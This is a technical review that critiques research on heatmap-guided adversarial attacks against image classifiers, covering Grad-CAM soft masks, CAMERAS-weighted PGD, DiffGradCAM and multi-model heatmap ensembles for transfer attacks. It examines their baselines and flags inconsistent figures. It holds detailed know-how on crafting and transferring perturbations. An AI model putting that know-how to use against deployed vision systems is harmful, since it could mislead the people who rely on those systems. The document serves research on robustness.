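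Hu and colleagues compared their map with random selection at a range of areas, and the map always produced the higher loss. This is good evidence that Integrated Gradients picks out steeper pixels than chance does. But they chose random pixels, not connected regions, and plotted only the loss, so it isn't known how many of the 76.06% of successful FGSM attacks at 40% coverage a random mask would have achieved. Lunga and Sreehari report no such comparison for their Grad-CAM masks, in loss or in accuracy.

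## Weighting the perturbation by the heatmap, and how precise the map must be

A hard mask sets the same limit on changes to every pixel above the threshold, however hot the pixel is. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Image Patches Based on Network Explanations*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead used a soft mask, which gives hotter pixels a larger share of the perturbation. They revised the paper in 2021 and published a journal version, *Visually imperceptible adversarial patch attacks*, in 2022. In both versions, they claim that changes to the highlighted region are more effective than changes elsewhere. Most of their experiments don't test this claim, although their success rates are excellent.

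### The contributing feature region

The method starts with the Grad-CAM map $L$ for the image's class and a threshold $\tau$. Qian and colleagues call the pixels at or above $\tau$ the contributing feature region. The soft mask divides each heatmap value in the region by the sum of all the values there:

$$M_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{L_i}{\sum_{j:\,L_j\ge\tau}L_j}&\text{if }L_i\ge\tau,\\[2mm]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

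If four pixels have heat 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\tau=0.2$, the last pixel drops out. The heats of the other three add up to 2, so their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The weights always add up to 1, so they get smaller as the region grows. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed 2,333 of the 3,072 colour values in an image on average, or about 778 pixels, which gives an average weight of about 0.0013. This matters because of how the mask enters the update:

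$$\delta\leftarrow M\odot\big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta(1/F)\big),$$

where $F$ is the attack's objective and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask multiplies the whole perturbation at every step, including what earlier steps built up, so a typical pixel keeps only about 0.13% of its previous change. Taken literally, the formula makes the final perturbation almost entirely the product of the last step, whereas PGD accumulates its steps.

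The code may have rescaled the weights so that the largest was 1, but repeated multiplication would still distort them. After 30 equal steps, a pixel with weight 1 would have moved 30 steps, while a pixel with weight 0.5 would have moved only about one. Applying the mask to the gradient alone would avoid the problem.

### A loss that fades when the model is confident

The attack maximises

$$F=\frac{J}{T}+\frac{\beta}{\|\delta\|_2},\qquad J=-\log p_y,$$

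where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. The first term rewards mistakes and the second rewards small perturbations. Qian and colleagues set $\beta=1$ and call $T$ the inverse temperature.

Qian and colleagues introduced $T$ because the slopes of the cross-entropy loss $J$ are tiny when the model is very confident. The slope with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y-1$. At $p_y=0.9999$ that is only $-0.0001$, and the slopes for all the other logits add up to 0.0001, so a small change to the image hardly affects the loss. This mostly doesn't matter for FGSM and PGD, which use only the signs of the pixel slopes, but Qian and colleagues' update uses their size.

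Temperature comes from distillation, which trains one network on another's softened probabilities. Distillation divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, whereas Qian and colleagues divide the finished loss, which only rescales it. For two classes whose logits differ by 10, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of about 0.000045. Dividing the loss by $T=0.1$ raises this to 0.00045. Dividing the logits by 10 instead would raise it to 0.027, about 600 times the original value.

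$T$ still matters, because it changes the balance between the two terms. The attack minimises $1/F$, and differentiating shows that it multiplies the pixel gradient $\nabla J$ by

$$\frac{T}{(J+Tb)^2},\qquad b=\frac{\beta}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

With $\|\delta\|_2=1.56$, the attack's mean length on CIFAR-10, the multipliers are:

| $T$ | True class at 99.99% | True class at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
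| 1 | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 236 | 0.02 |

A small $T$ amplifies the signal while the model is confident, then damps it as the image nears the decision boundary. This fits Qian and colleagues' results. With $T=0.1$, the success rate reached 100% on both datasets after 30 iterations. It was lowest at $T=2$ and also declined when $T$ fell below 0.1. They attribute this decline to the loss moving too far from its original value, but damping near the boundary is a more specific explanation.

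The reward from the L2 term grows without limit as the perturbation shrinks to zero, so $F$ is highest for an image that has barely changed and that the classifier still gets right. Qian and colleagues take the 100% success rate as a sign that their objective can find the global optimum, but an attack that reached this optimum would fail. The method's success must therefore come from its starting point, step size and stopping point. Subtracting a penalty such as $\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$ from the loss would discourage large changes without creating this problem.

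### Success and distortion

Qian and colleagues compared the method with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small successful perturbation instead of using up a fixed perturbation budget. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-19 on ILSVRC2012, the 1,000-class ImageNet competition dataset. The attacks were white-box and untargeted. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label on an image that all the models had classified correctly. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

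| Dataset and attack | Success | Values changed | L2 | L∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 93.18% | 99.6% | 5.57 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 97.44% | 92.2% | 21.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, soft mask | 100% | 75.9% | 1.56 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| ILSVRC2012, PGD | 97.70% | 100% | 373.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| ILSVRC2012, C&W | 99.33% | 100% | 297.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ILSVRC2012, soft mask | 100% | 65.4% | 42.94 | 0.28 | 0.99 |

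The soft-mask attack did best on every measure shown, but its "patch" is large, covering about three quarters of a CIFAR-10 image and two thirds of an ILSVRC2012 image.

The distortion figures also contain impossible values. PGD had an $\epsilon$ of 16 on the 0–255 scale, which is 0.063 on the 0–1 scale, yet its L∞ sizes are 0.16 and 0.93. If no value in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by more than 0.93, the L2 length can't exceed 361, but the figure for PGD is 373.95. A variant of the one-pixel attack changed five pixels, or 15 colour values, by at most 1 each, so its summed change can't exceed 15, but the figure is 24.89. The figures evidently mix scales or contain errors, so the ratios between them are unreliable. The SSIM scores still suggest that the soft-mask images were closer to the originals.

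Qian and colleagues show example images for which they held all three attacks to the same L2 length, 2 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ILSVRC2012, but they don't report success rates at those lengths. As with a hard mask, restricting the perturbation can't by itself explain a higher success rate. The soft-mask attack also used a different loss and had no L∞ limit, and either difference could account for its lead over PGD.

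Their own test of the threshold also supports this. As $\tau$ rose from zero, the attack changed fewer pixels but its success rate stayed the same. They conclude that the most important pixels remain in the region at every threshold. But the attack may instead have been strong enough to succeed whatever the region's size. It succeeded just as often at $\tau=0$, where the threshold excludes no pixels, although the soft weights still favour hot ones.

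On networks with adversarial training, the soft-mask attack again had the highest success rate. Against a ResNet-18 trained on PGD images with $\epsilon=8/255$, it succeeded on 77.39% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.71% for C&W and 57.57% for PGD. This training prepares a network for changes up to 8/255, but the soft-mask attack can exceed that limit. On the undefended VGG-19, its largest change averaged 0.28, or about 71/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Qian and colleagues don't report the perturbation sizes on the adversarially trained networks.

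They also measured transfer between three VGG and two ResNet models on CIFAR-10, using each in turn as the surrogate. The soft-mask perturbations lowered the other models' accuracy more than PGD, C&W or M-DI²-FGSM, an iterative form of FGSM designed to transfer. The attacks ranked in the same order on ILSVRC2012. All these networks are older CNNs from two families. The perturbations also weren't matched for size, so the heatmap may not be why they transferred.

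### Tests of other regions

To show that the region matters, Qian and colleagues blanked parts of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with $\tau=0.2$. Setting the region to zero lowered accuracy by at least 60%, while setting everything else to zero lowered it by at most 3%. But the two areas probably differed greatly in size. If the region covered about three quarters of the image, as in the main attack, the first test removed three times as many pixels as the second. Blanking a random area the same size as the region would have shown how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the heatmap.

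Blanking also differs from an adversarial change in that it removes the evidence in a region, whereas an attack can add misleading evidence to a region that had none. In the same study, LaVAN, an attack that paints a small, conspicuous patch, succeeded on 95.10% of ILSVRC2012 images when the patch was near a corner. So an attack doesn't need to touch the object if its changes are allowed to be large and visible.

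Restrained changes do seem to work better on the object than on the background. In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, Dong and colleagues (2020) found that perturbing the background was less useful than perturbing the salient object. They changed only salient regions and changed every pixel in a superpixel, a small cluster of similar neighbouring pixels, by the same amount. The attack remained effective under these constraints and withstood image-processing defences better than existing attacks did. Ozbulak and colleagues likewise found an advantage for a central square, but neither result requires the finely graded weights of a soft mask.

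### Recomputing the map during the attack

Qian and colleagues compute the heatmap once, from the clean image. Zhu and Jiang (2023), in *A non-global disturbance targeted adversarial example algorithm combined with C&W and Grad-Cam*, recompute it as the attack proceeds. They start from the targeted version of C&W, whose standard form minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{j\ne t}z_j(x+\delta)-z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

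Here $t$ is the target class, $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which the attacker wants the target to lead. The second term uses logits directly, so its gradient stays useful even when the softmax probability is 0.9999. This addresses the fading gradient more directly than dividing cross-entropy by $T$.

During the search, Zhu and Jiang use Grad-CAM to find the salient regions for the source and target classes. They gradually shield the other regions from change and fine-tune what remains. Using both maps makes sense because a targeted attack aims to weaken the source class and strengthen the target. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* divides perturbations into those that mainly suppress the true class, those that mainly promote the target, and those that do both, and matches them to the class-specific regions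 of a CAM map. A map of the source class alone would leave out regions where the attacker could strengthen the target.

The 2 × 2 example from the introduction to Grad-CAM shows why a fixed map can go out of date. The top row had heat values of 2 and 1, so after normalisation a threshold of 0.6 kept only the top-left cell. Suppose the attack lowers the top-left activation in the first feature map from 4 to 1 and the channel weights stay the same. The top row's heat values then become 0.5 and 1. A recomputed mask would select the top-right cell, while a fixed mask would keep the attack on the top-left cell, where it had already removed most of the evidence.

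Updating the map also slows the attack, because each new map needs another gradient computation. This took about 52 milliseconds in a timing test in *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025). At that speed, updating at every step adds about 1.6 seconds to a 30-step attack and 52 seconds to a 1,000-step C&W attack. The attacker also needs a rule for pixels that leave the mask. Undoing their changes may restore the correct label, but keeping the changes lets the altered area grow with every update. Gradual shielding followed by fine-tuning gives the search time to make up for the pixels it loses.

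Zhu and Jiang report that their attack has a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) than comparable attacks and still succeeds after several defensive treatments of the image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared change. PSNR is therefore the perturbation's L2 length on a logarithmic scale, and halving every change raises it by about 6 decibels. The higher PSNR alone doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from updating the map, using two maps, or the final fine-tuning.

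### How enlargement blurs the boundary

Even an up-to-date map can be too coarse to separate an object from its background. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide. *CAMERAS* points out that interpolation therefore generates 99.9% of the values in the enlarged Grad-CAM map. The problem can be worse on small images. A network that shrinks its input 32-fold along each side would reduce a CIFAR-10 image to one cell. Versions designed for small images shrink the input less but still leave few cells.

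As in the 2 × 2 example, the position of the mask's edge depends on the interpolation. Between a cell with a heat of 1 and a neighbour with a heat of 0, a threshold of 0.6 puts the edge 12.8 pixels from the hot cell's centre, and a threshold of 0.2 puts it at 25.6 pixels. The object's outline could run anywhere between the two centres and the interpolated values would be the same.

The effect on the mask's area is larger. For a single hot cell surrounded by cold ones, the enlarged map exceeds $\tau$ over an area of

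$$4\,(1-\tau+\tau\ln\tau)$$

cells. A cell covers 1,024 pixels, so the mask contains about 1,960 pixels at $\tau=0.2$, 960 at 0.4 and 380 at 0.6. A fivefold difference in the number of editable pixels can thus come from the threshold alone. The cell's value also depends on pixels well outside its own square, because each convolutional layer combines information from a wider neighbourhood.

Whether this harms an attack depends on how small the perturbation must be. If the limit is loose, a blurred mask that includes the sensitive pixels can succeed just as often as a sharp one, as the threshold test by Qian and colleagues suggests. But the blurred mask can make the perturbation larger than necessary. If the loss responds to only half the pixels in a cell, a signed step over the whole cell has an L2 length about 41% greater than a step over that half, and the extra pixels add no first-order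 gain. A mask that is too small can exclude pixels that the attack needs.

### A sharper map for PGD

*CAMERAS* makes the map finer and keeps the position of each slope, which Grad-CAM averages away. The method enlarges the *image* to a series of sizes, up to about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, and computes the last layer's activations and slopes at each size. It uses only the sizes at which the network's prediction stays the same. It then resizes the results to match the original image, averages the activations and the slopes separately, and combines them position by position:

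$$\Psi=f\Big(\operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar W_k\odot\bar A_k\Big)\Big).$$

Here $\bar A_k$ is the averaged activation map for channel $k$, $\bar W_k$ is the averaged gradient map, and $f$ scales the result to between 0 and 1. When the image is enlarged to 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, ResNet-50's final grid has about 31 cells on each side, so each cell spans roughly 7 pixels of the original image instead of 32. Averaging over image sizes, rather than over positions as Grad-CAM does, is meant to suppress noise in the individual gradients.

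In the 2 × 2 example, multiplying each activation by its own slope leaves only the top-right cell. The top-left cell, the hottest in Grad-CAM, falls to zero because both its slopes are zero. This finer map is closer to the network's local behaviour, but it can still miss a place worth attacking. A small change in the bottom-left cell has a strong effect on the logit, yet the ReLU removes that cell because its product is negative.

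In standard localisation tests, the sharper map usually did better. With ResNet-50, its hottest point fell inside the right object in 94.2% of cases on the PASCAL VOC test images, against 90.4% for Grad-CAM. On COCO, a harder set of everyday scenes, the figures were 69.9% and 57.3%. With VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 86.6% to 86.2%. These scores depend only on where the hottest point falls, so they don't measure the accuracy of the map's edges.

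To steer PGD, *CAMERAS* uses the map as a preference in the objective. The attack aims for the class $t$ that the network considers least likely and minimises

$$J(x+\delta,t)+50\,\|\delta\odot(1-\Psi)\|_2.$$

The penalty does not apply to changes in pixels with $\Psi_i=1$ and applies in full to changes in pixels with $\Psi_i=0$. On the ImageNet validation images, this weighting reduced the average norm of the perturbation by 56.5% while ResNet-50's fooling confidence stayed at 99.99%.

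The comparison fixes the network, the images, the rule for choosing the target and the final confidence, and lets the size of the perturbation vary. It therefore shows how much each attack changed the image to reach the same confidence, which is more informative than comparing success rates between attacks that changed the image by different amounts. It doesn't show which attack would succeed more often under the same limit on perturbation size, and confidence is a different measure from success rate, which counts the images on which an attack succeeds.

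The main weakness is the baseline, ordinary PGD, which does not penalize large perturbations and may move every pixel to the edge of its budget even after the network is confidently wrong. Adding any penalty on size would shorten the perturbation. In the four-pixel example with slopes 4, 3, 1 and 1, the full signed step had an L2 length of 0.2 and gained 0.9. The shortest perturbation with the same gain has a length of 0.173, which is 13% shorter, and finding it requires no heatmap. If the slopes of a large image followed a normal distribution, the reduction would be about 20%.

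The reported comparison is with ordinary PGD, so the 56.5% combines the effects of the penalty, the map and its resolution. A better control would use the same penalty with $\Psi=0$ everywhere, which would penalize changes to every pixel equally. Repeating the test with a Grad-CAM map would show what the extra resolution contributes, and a shuffled map would show whether the placement of the map's values matters.

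If the norm is L2 and every altered pixel moves by the same amount, cutting the perturbation's length by 56.5% is equivalent to altering only 19% of the pixels instead of all of them. Grad-CAM could easily produce a region that small with a suitable threshold. The result therefore shows that PGD can reach high confidence with much less change, but not that a high-resolution map is necessary.

### A map of one logit can miss the decision

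Sharper edges don't help if the map explains the wrong quantity. Grad-CAM follows a single logit, but the softmax probability of a class depends only on the differences between logits:

$$p_c=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{z_j-z_c}}.$$

Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Piland and colleagues build their alternative to Grad-CAM on this fact.

Consider an invented classifier that must choose between dog and wolf, with logits that are sums of contributions from three regions:

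| Region | Contribution to dog | Contribution to wolf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Muzzle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The heatmap for the dog logit is hottest on the fur, but halving the fur's contribution lowers the dog and wolf logits by 2.5 each, so the classifier still chooses dog. Removing the muzzle's contribution leaves dog at 5 and wolf at 6, so the label changes to wolf. A threshold of 0.5 on the normalised dog map would keep the fur and exclude the muzzle.

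An attacker could still use the fur by altering it in some other way that affects the two logits differently, but the map doesn't show that such a change exists. The map also gives the background a value of zero, even though strengthening the wolf evidence there would flip the label.

DiffGradCAM replaces the class logit in Grad-CAM with the difference

$$\Delta^c=z_c-b(\text{the other logits}),$$

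where $b$ can be the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or a smooth compromise called log-sum-exp. The rest of the calculation is the same. For an untargeted attack, the maximum is the natural choice because the label changes when the strongest rival overtakes class $c$. For a targeted attack, the attacker would subtract the target's logit. Either way, the map still passes through a ReLU, which is a reason to compute separate maps for the source and target classes.

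Piland and colleagues compared the versions with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet images and four networks. The mean version produced maps almost identical to Grad-CAM's, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the contributions of 999 rivals largely cancel out in the average. For the maximum version, the mean squared difference on ResNet-50 was 0.0858, or a typical gap of about 0.29 at each point. So on an ordinary network, using the margin over the strongest rival instead of one logit can change the map considerably.

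They treat similarity to Grad-CAM as an advantage and recommend the mean as a replacement. For choosing attack regions, the disagreement is more interesting because it shows how often the evidence for a class differs from the evidence that separates it from the closest competing class. They didn't use any of the maps to guide an attack, so we don't know whether the maximum gives a better mask.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned ImageNet networks for one epoch to produce misleading heatmaps, with the heat directed towards the borders of the image. On ResNet-50, this changed Grad-CAM's maps by a mean squared difference of 0.2318, compared with 0.0567 for the mean version of DiffGradCAM. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer CNN, the mean version's maps changed slightly more than Grad-CAM's, by 0.1153 against 0.1109. They also trained networks to detect attempts to deceive an iris scanner, by sorting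 images into seven classes such as real, printed and synthetic irises. Networks trained with the misleading maps reached 97.66% accuracy, about the same as the 97.23% for networks trained with regions marked by people. A network can therefore predict well and still produce a misleading heatmap, and a mask taken from that heatmap could direct the attack to the border of the image.

Raising a single logit changes its gap with every other logit, and the gaps stay the same only when the same amount is added to all of them. Piland and colleagues also argue that DiffGradCAM is robust because inflating one logit leaves the gaps unchanged, which is incorrect, so the measured resistance must have another explanation.

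### What the sanity checks found

A more basic test is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the first layer, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. If the two are still similar once every layer is random, the map can't explain the learned decision. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

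Grad-CAM and plain input-gradient maps passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomised, and they became more disconnected when the labels were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by the output of guided backpropagation, failed. Guided backpropagation produces crisp, detailed images by discarding negative gradients, but those images hardly changed when the weights did, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network. An attacker who wants a more precise mask could easily choose Guided Grad-CAM for its fine outlines and end up following the edges in the photograph.

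Grad-CAM's pass was less clear when Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from Inception v3 using SSIM. By that measure, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those from the two methods that failed. Smooth, enlarged maps may resemble each other in structure even when their hot spots differ. For Integrated Gradients, which Hu and colleagues used for their masks, randomisation made the signs of the scores unrelated to the originals, but their absolute sizes still followed the object's outline. A mask that selects pixels by absolute size could therefore partly reflect the picture instead of the network.

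*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the images. It used pictures of two objects and networks trained to identify one of them, so the relevant region was known. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the randomisation test under those conditions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer kind of image classifier and again obtains different levels of similarity from two correlation measures.

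A map can pass these tests and still be of little use to an attacker, because it can change completely when the weights change and still highlight pixels where the loss is flat. The more relevant quantity is the share of the total loss slope inside the mask, which anyone with white-box access can compute. By the rule derived for hard masks, a region covering 76% of an image must hold more than 87% of the slope for its signed step to beat a full-image signed step of equal L2 length. Qian and colleagues use regions of about that size on CIFAR-10 but don't report the share.

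## Attacking an unseen classifier with heatmaps from several models

Most of the attacks described so far took their heatmap from the target network itself. An attacker who can't inspect that network has to compute the heatmap on a surrogate model, and this heatmap may highlight regions that the target ignores. *Enhance Stealthiness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Class Activation Mapping Ensemble Attack* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this by combining heatmaps from three surrogates. The attack fooled other classifiers more often than competing attacks did with the same number of steps, but this seems to be mainly because it took larger steps.

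### Why a perturbation can fail on another model

The perturbation $\delta$ is computed from the slopes of the surrogate's loss, which differ from those of the target's loss. If $h$ is the vector of slopes of the target's loss, $\delta$ raises that loss by about $\sum_i h_i\delta_i$, whichever model was used to compute $\delta$.

Take the four-pixel image again, with surrogate slopes $g=(4,3,1,1)$, and suppose the target's slopes are $h=(3,-2,2,1)$. A signed step with $\epsilon=0.1$ has these first-order gains:

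| Pixels the attack may change | Gain on surrogate | Gain on target |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| First two | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| First three | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All except the second | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the surrogate's heatmap keeps only the first two pixels, the mask removes 22% of the gain on the surrogate but 75% on the target. Adding the third pixel from a second model's heatmap recovers part of the lost gain.

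The last row shows how a mask could help. At equal $\epsilon$, a masked step can't beat the full step on the model that supplied the gradient, but it can on another model if the mask leaves out pixels on which the two models disagree. A single surrogate's heatmap contains no information about that disagreement.

Repeated steps can make the mismatch worse, because the perturbation adapts to details of the surrogate. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) calls this overfitting to the local model. In tests by Xia and colleagues, images made with ten steps of PGD on ResNet-50 fooled that model every time, but fooled ResNet-18 only 44% of the time and ViT only 5%. ViT is a vision transformer, which compares patches of the picture with each other instead of sliding filters over it as the ResNets do. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues,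 2022) adds that the heatmap has to transfer as well as the perturbation, and that both depend on how similar the surrogate is to the target.

### How the combined map works

Attacks with several surrogates usually average the models' outputs or losses. Xia and colleagues combine the heatmaps instead and take the direction of change from one model, ResNet-50. The heatmaps come from Wide ResNet-101, Inception and ResNet-34, which they selected because their hot regions are large. At each pixel, the attack uses the highest of the three heat values:

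$$M_i=\max(m_i^1,m_i^2,m_i^3),\qquad x_i^{t+1}=x_i^t+\lambda\alpha w\,M_i\operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_i).$$

Here $\lambda$ and $w$ are constants that scale the step, and $\tilde g$ is a gradient smoothed with VMIFGSM. This iterative form of FGSM carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps and corrects it with gradients from nearby images. The heatmaps come from a variant of Grad-CAM that gives more weight to gradients where the activation is strong.

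Taking the maximum increases the map's total weight as well as making it less specific to one model. If two models give four pixels the weights (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.3), the combined map is (1, 0.6, 1, 0.3). Its weights add up to 2.9, compared with 1.8 and 1.9 for the separate maps, so each step changes the image more in total.

The loss has a second term, which rewards distance between the altered image and the combined heatmap. Xia and colleagues say this improves transfer, but the term compares pixel brightness with heatmap values, and it's unclear why increasing the difference between them should fool another classifier.

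### Results on 13 classifiers

The tests used images from the ILSVRC2012 validation set, an L∞ limit of 16/255, and 13 target models ranging from AlexNet to the newer ConvNeXt and ViT. After ten steps, the untargeted attack had an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 54.8% for VMIFGSM and 29.4% for TPGD, a PGD variant from research on adversarial training. The published advantages of 11.69% and 37.15% over these methods are therefore differences in percentage points. The attack succeeded about 21% more often than VMIFGSM.

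The smaller figure matters more because TPGD was a weak baseline. It fooled ResNet-50, the model it was built on, only 63% of the time. The combined-map attack outperformed VMIFGSM on 12 targets and tied with it at 100% on ResNet-50. It succeeded on 48% of images against ConvNeXt and 33% against ViT, compared with 36% and 23% for VMIFGSM.

Four of the 13 targets had supplied the gradient or the heatmaps, so they weren't unseen. Excluding them raises the combined-map attack's advantage over VMIFGSM to 12.6 points, but the combined-map attack used information from four models and VMIFGSM used only one. SVRE was the only baseline that used several surrogates, but they were a different set. It averaged 21%, below plain PGD's 33%, even though it was designed to transfer. VMIFGSM applied to the average loss of the same four models would have been a better control.

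The test set also seems to have been small. Most of the unrounded success rates are multiples of 1/120, which suggests 120 images. At that size, a 70% success rate has a sampling error of about 8 points either way. The advantage is consistent across the targets, but all of them were tested on the same few images.

The targeted attack's average success rate after 11 steps was 66% with the combined maps and 43% with VMIFGSM. Xia and colleagues count an attack as successful if ResNet-50 outputs the chosen label and the target model is also misled. By that definition, no target model could have a higher rate than ResNet-50, but VGG-16's rate is 99.17% and ResNet-50's is 97.50%. The rates probably include cases where the target model output any wrong label, so they don't show that it output the chosen one.

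### Fewer steps or larger steps

The advantage was largest when the attacks had few steps. An appendix lists the success rate after each step and labels the target ResNet-50, but its ten-step results match those for Wide ResNet-50 in the main experiment. Against that model, the combined-map attack had a success rate of 80.0% after nine steps, compared with 59.2% for VMIFGSM. By step 20, both had reached 86.7%.

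Xia and colleagues attribute the faster progress to concentrating changes in important regions. But with their settings, $\lambda=0.75$ and $w=2$, a pixel with a heat of 1 changes by $1.5\alpha$ at each step, while VMIFGSM changes every pixel by $\alpha$. Any pixel with a heat above about 0.67 therefore changes faster than it would under VMIFGSM.

If the heatmap peaks at 1, seven steps of the combined-map attack can change the hottest pixel by $10.5\alpha$, about as much as ten steps of VMIFGSM. Comparing the two at similar largest changes gives a different picture:

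| Combined maps: steps and largest change | Success | VMIFGSM: steps and largest change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps, 10.5α | 70.0% | 10 steps, 10α | 70.0% |
| 9 steps, 13.5α | 80.0% | 14 steps, 14α | 78.3% |
| 12 steps, 18α | 84.2% | 18 steps, 18α | 83.3% |
| 16 steps, 24α | 86.7% | 24 steps, 24α | 88.3% |

The advantage almost disappears. An attacker limited to few steps could probably get most of the benefit by making VMIFGSM's steps larger, since ten steps of 1/500 changed no pixel by more than about 5/255, well below the permitted 16/255. The targeted attack used $w=4$, which lets the hottest pixels change three times as fast as under VMIFGSM, and its advantage was correspondingly larger.

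Xia and colleagues partly concede the point in the appendix, where they say that the weighted changes are larger than the unweighted ones when there are few steps, and that the images look worse as a result. This is the closest they come to stating a limitation. They promise in the introduction to discuss limitations at the end, but their conclusion only lists plans to improve transfer and to try reinforcement learning and meta-learning.

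### Image quality

The heatmap does seem to reduce the total change needed for a given success rate. In a separate comparison, Xia and colleagues reported image quality with their attack and VMIFGSM at the same average success rate. TPGD changed the images less but succeeded far less often:

| Goal and attack | Average success | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, TPGD | 37% | 31.54 | 0.89 |
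| Untargeted, VMIFGSM | 71% | 29.41 | 0.81 |
| Untargeted, combined maps | 71% | 30.10 | 0.85 |
| Targeted, VMIFGSM | 65% | 28.44 | 0.78 |
| Targeted, combined maps | 65% | 30.38 | 0.86 |

Higher PSNR and SSIM mean that an image is closer to the original. The introduction lists "reductions" of 0.69 in PSNR and 0.04 in SSIM among the method's gains over VMIFGSM, but the results show increases of those amounts, so the method did improve image quality. The text also mistakenly calls the targeted attack's increase in SSIM a reduction.

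The improvement for the untargeted attack is small, however. The reported L2 value falls by 13%, from 182.64 to 158.56, but the L2 values appear to be squared lengths, because for 224 × 224 colour images they match the mean squared change multiplied by the number of colour values. If so, the perturbation is only about 7% shorter. By PSNR, the images' quality is closer to VMIFGSM's than to TPGD's, although the abstract says it is close to TPGD's. The targeted attack has a more substantial gain of nearly 2 decibels.

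### One map or several

Xia and colleagues also tested the attack with the same surrogate for the gradient and the heatmap, presumably ResNet-50. Their results allow a comparison with VMIFGSM, which uses no heatmap:

| Target | No map | One model's map | Three maps combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 47.5% | 73% |
| ResNet-34 | 63% | 50.0% | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 61% | 47.5% | 74% |
| ConvNeXt | 36% | 29.2% | 48% |
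| ViT | 23% | 12.5% | 33% |
| RegNet | 60% | 51.7% | 75% |

A single model's heatmap made transfer worse on all six targets, as in the four-pixel example. This is the study's best evidence for combining heatmaps. The larger steps alone don't explain the result if both versions used the same constants, but the combined map's larger area might. One could test whether the other models contribute anything besides area by enlarging the single map until its average weight matches the combined map's.

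The table leaves out six other targets from the same experiment because their results look wrong. With one surrogate, the success rate on each was exactly zero. Yet ordinary attacks fooled one of them, Wide ResNet-50, on more than a fifth of the images after a single tiny step, so the zeros look like missing or failed runs. The rates on these six targets are also zero or nearly zero when uniform random, Gaussian or CALM weights (from another attribution method) replace the heatmap, so those comparisons are unreliable too.

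The control that weighted every pixel equally had the same untargeted success rates as VNIFGSM, a close relative of VMIFGSM, on all 13 targets, so it was probably just VNIFGSM with its ordinary step size. It averaged 53.2%, about 13 percentage points less than the combined-map attack, but this difference again includes the effect of the combined-map attack's larger steps.

An ablation on Wide ResNet-101 tested versions of the method with parts removed, using seven steps for each. With the ordinary loss alone, the attack succeeded 53.3% of the time. Adding only the heatmap weights raised this to 65.8%, adding only the distance term lowered it to 52.5%, and adding both raised it to 70.0%. In the targeted version, adding the distance term alone lowered success from 45.8% to 36.7%, and adding it to the weights raised success by less than one percentage point. Wide ResNet-101 also supplied one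 of the heatmaps, so the test doesn't measure what each part contributes on an unseen model.

### Defended targets and later comparisons

Adversarial training removed nearly all of the combined-map attack's advantage over VMIFGSM. The untargeted combined-map attack lowered accuracy from 65% to 59%, 68% to 64% and 73% to 66% on three adversarially trained models, and left it at 61% on a fourth. Accuracy under VMIFGSM was the same on three of the four models and one point higher on the other. The combined-map attack kept a larger advantage against a ResNet-50 protected by feature squeezing, which simplifies an image to remove small perturbations. It lowered the model's accuracy to 16%, compared with 23% for VMIFGSM.

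*MixCam attack boosting the transferability of adversarial example* (2024) reports that MixCam, which uses fused activation maps, had a higher success rate than competing attacks against adversarially trained models, by an average of 11.7% with one surrogate and 10.7% with several. MixCam is an input transformation, meaning it alters the images from which the attack computes its gradients, so these results are not a test of weighting each pixel's change by its heat.

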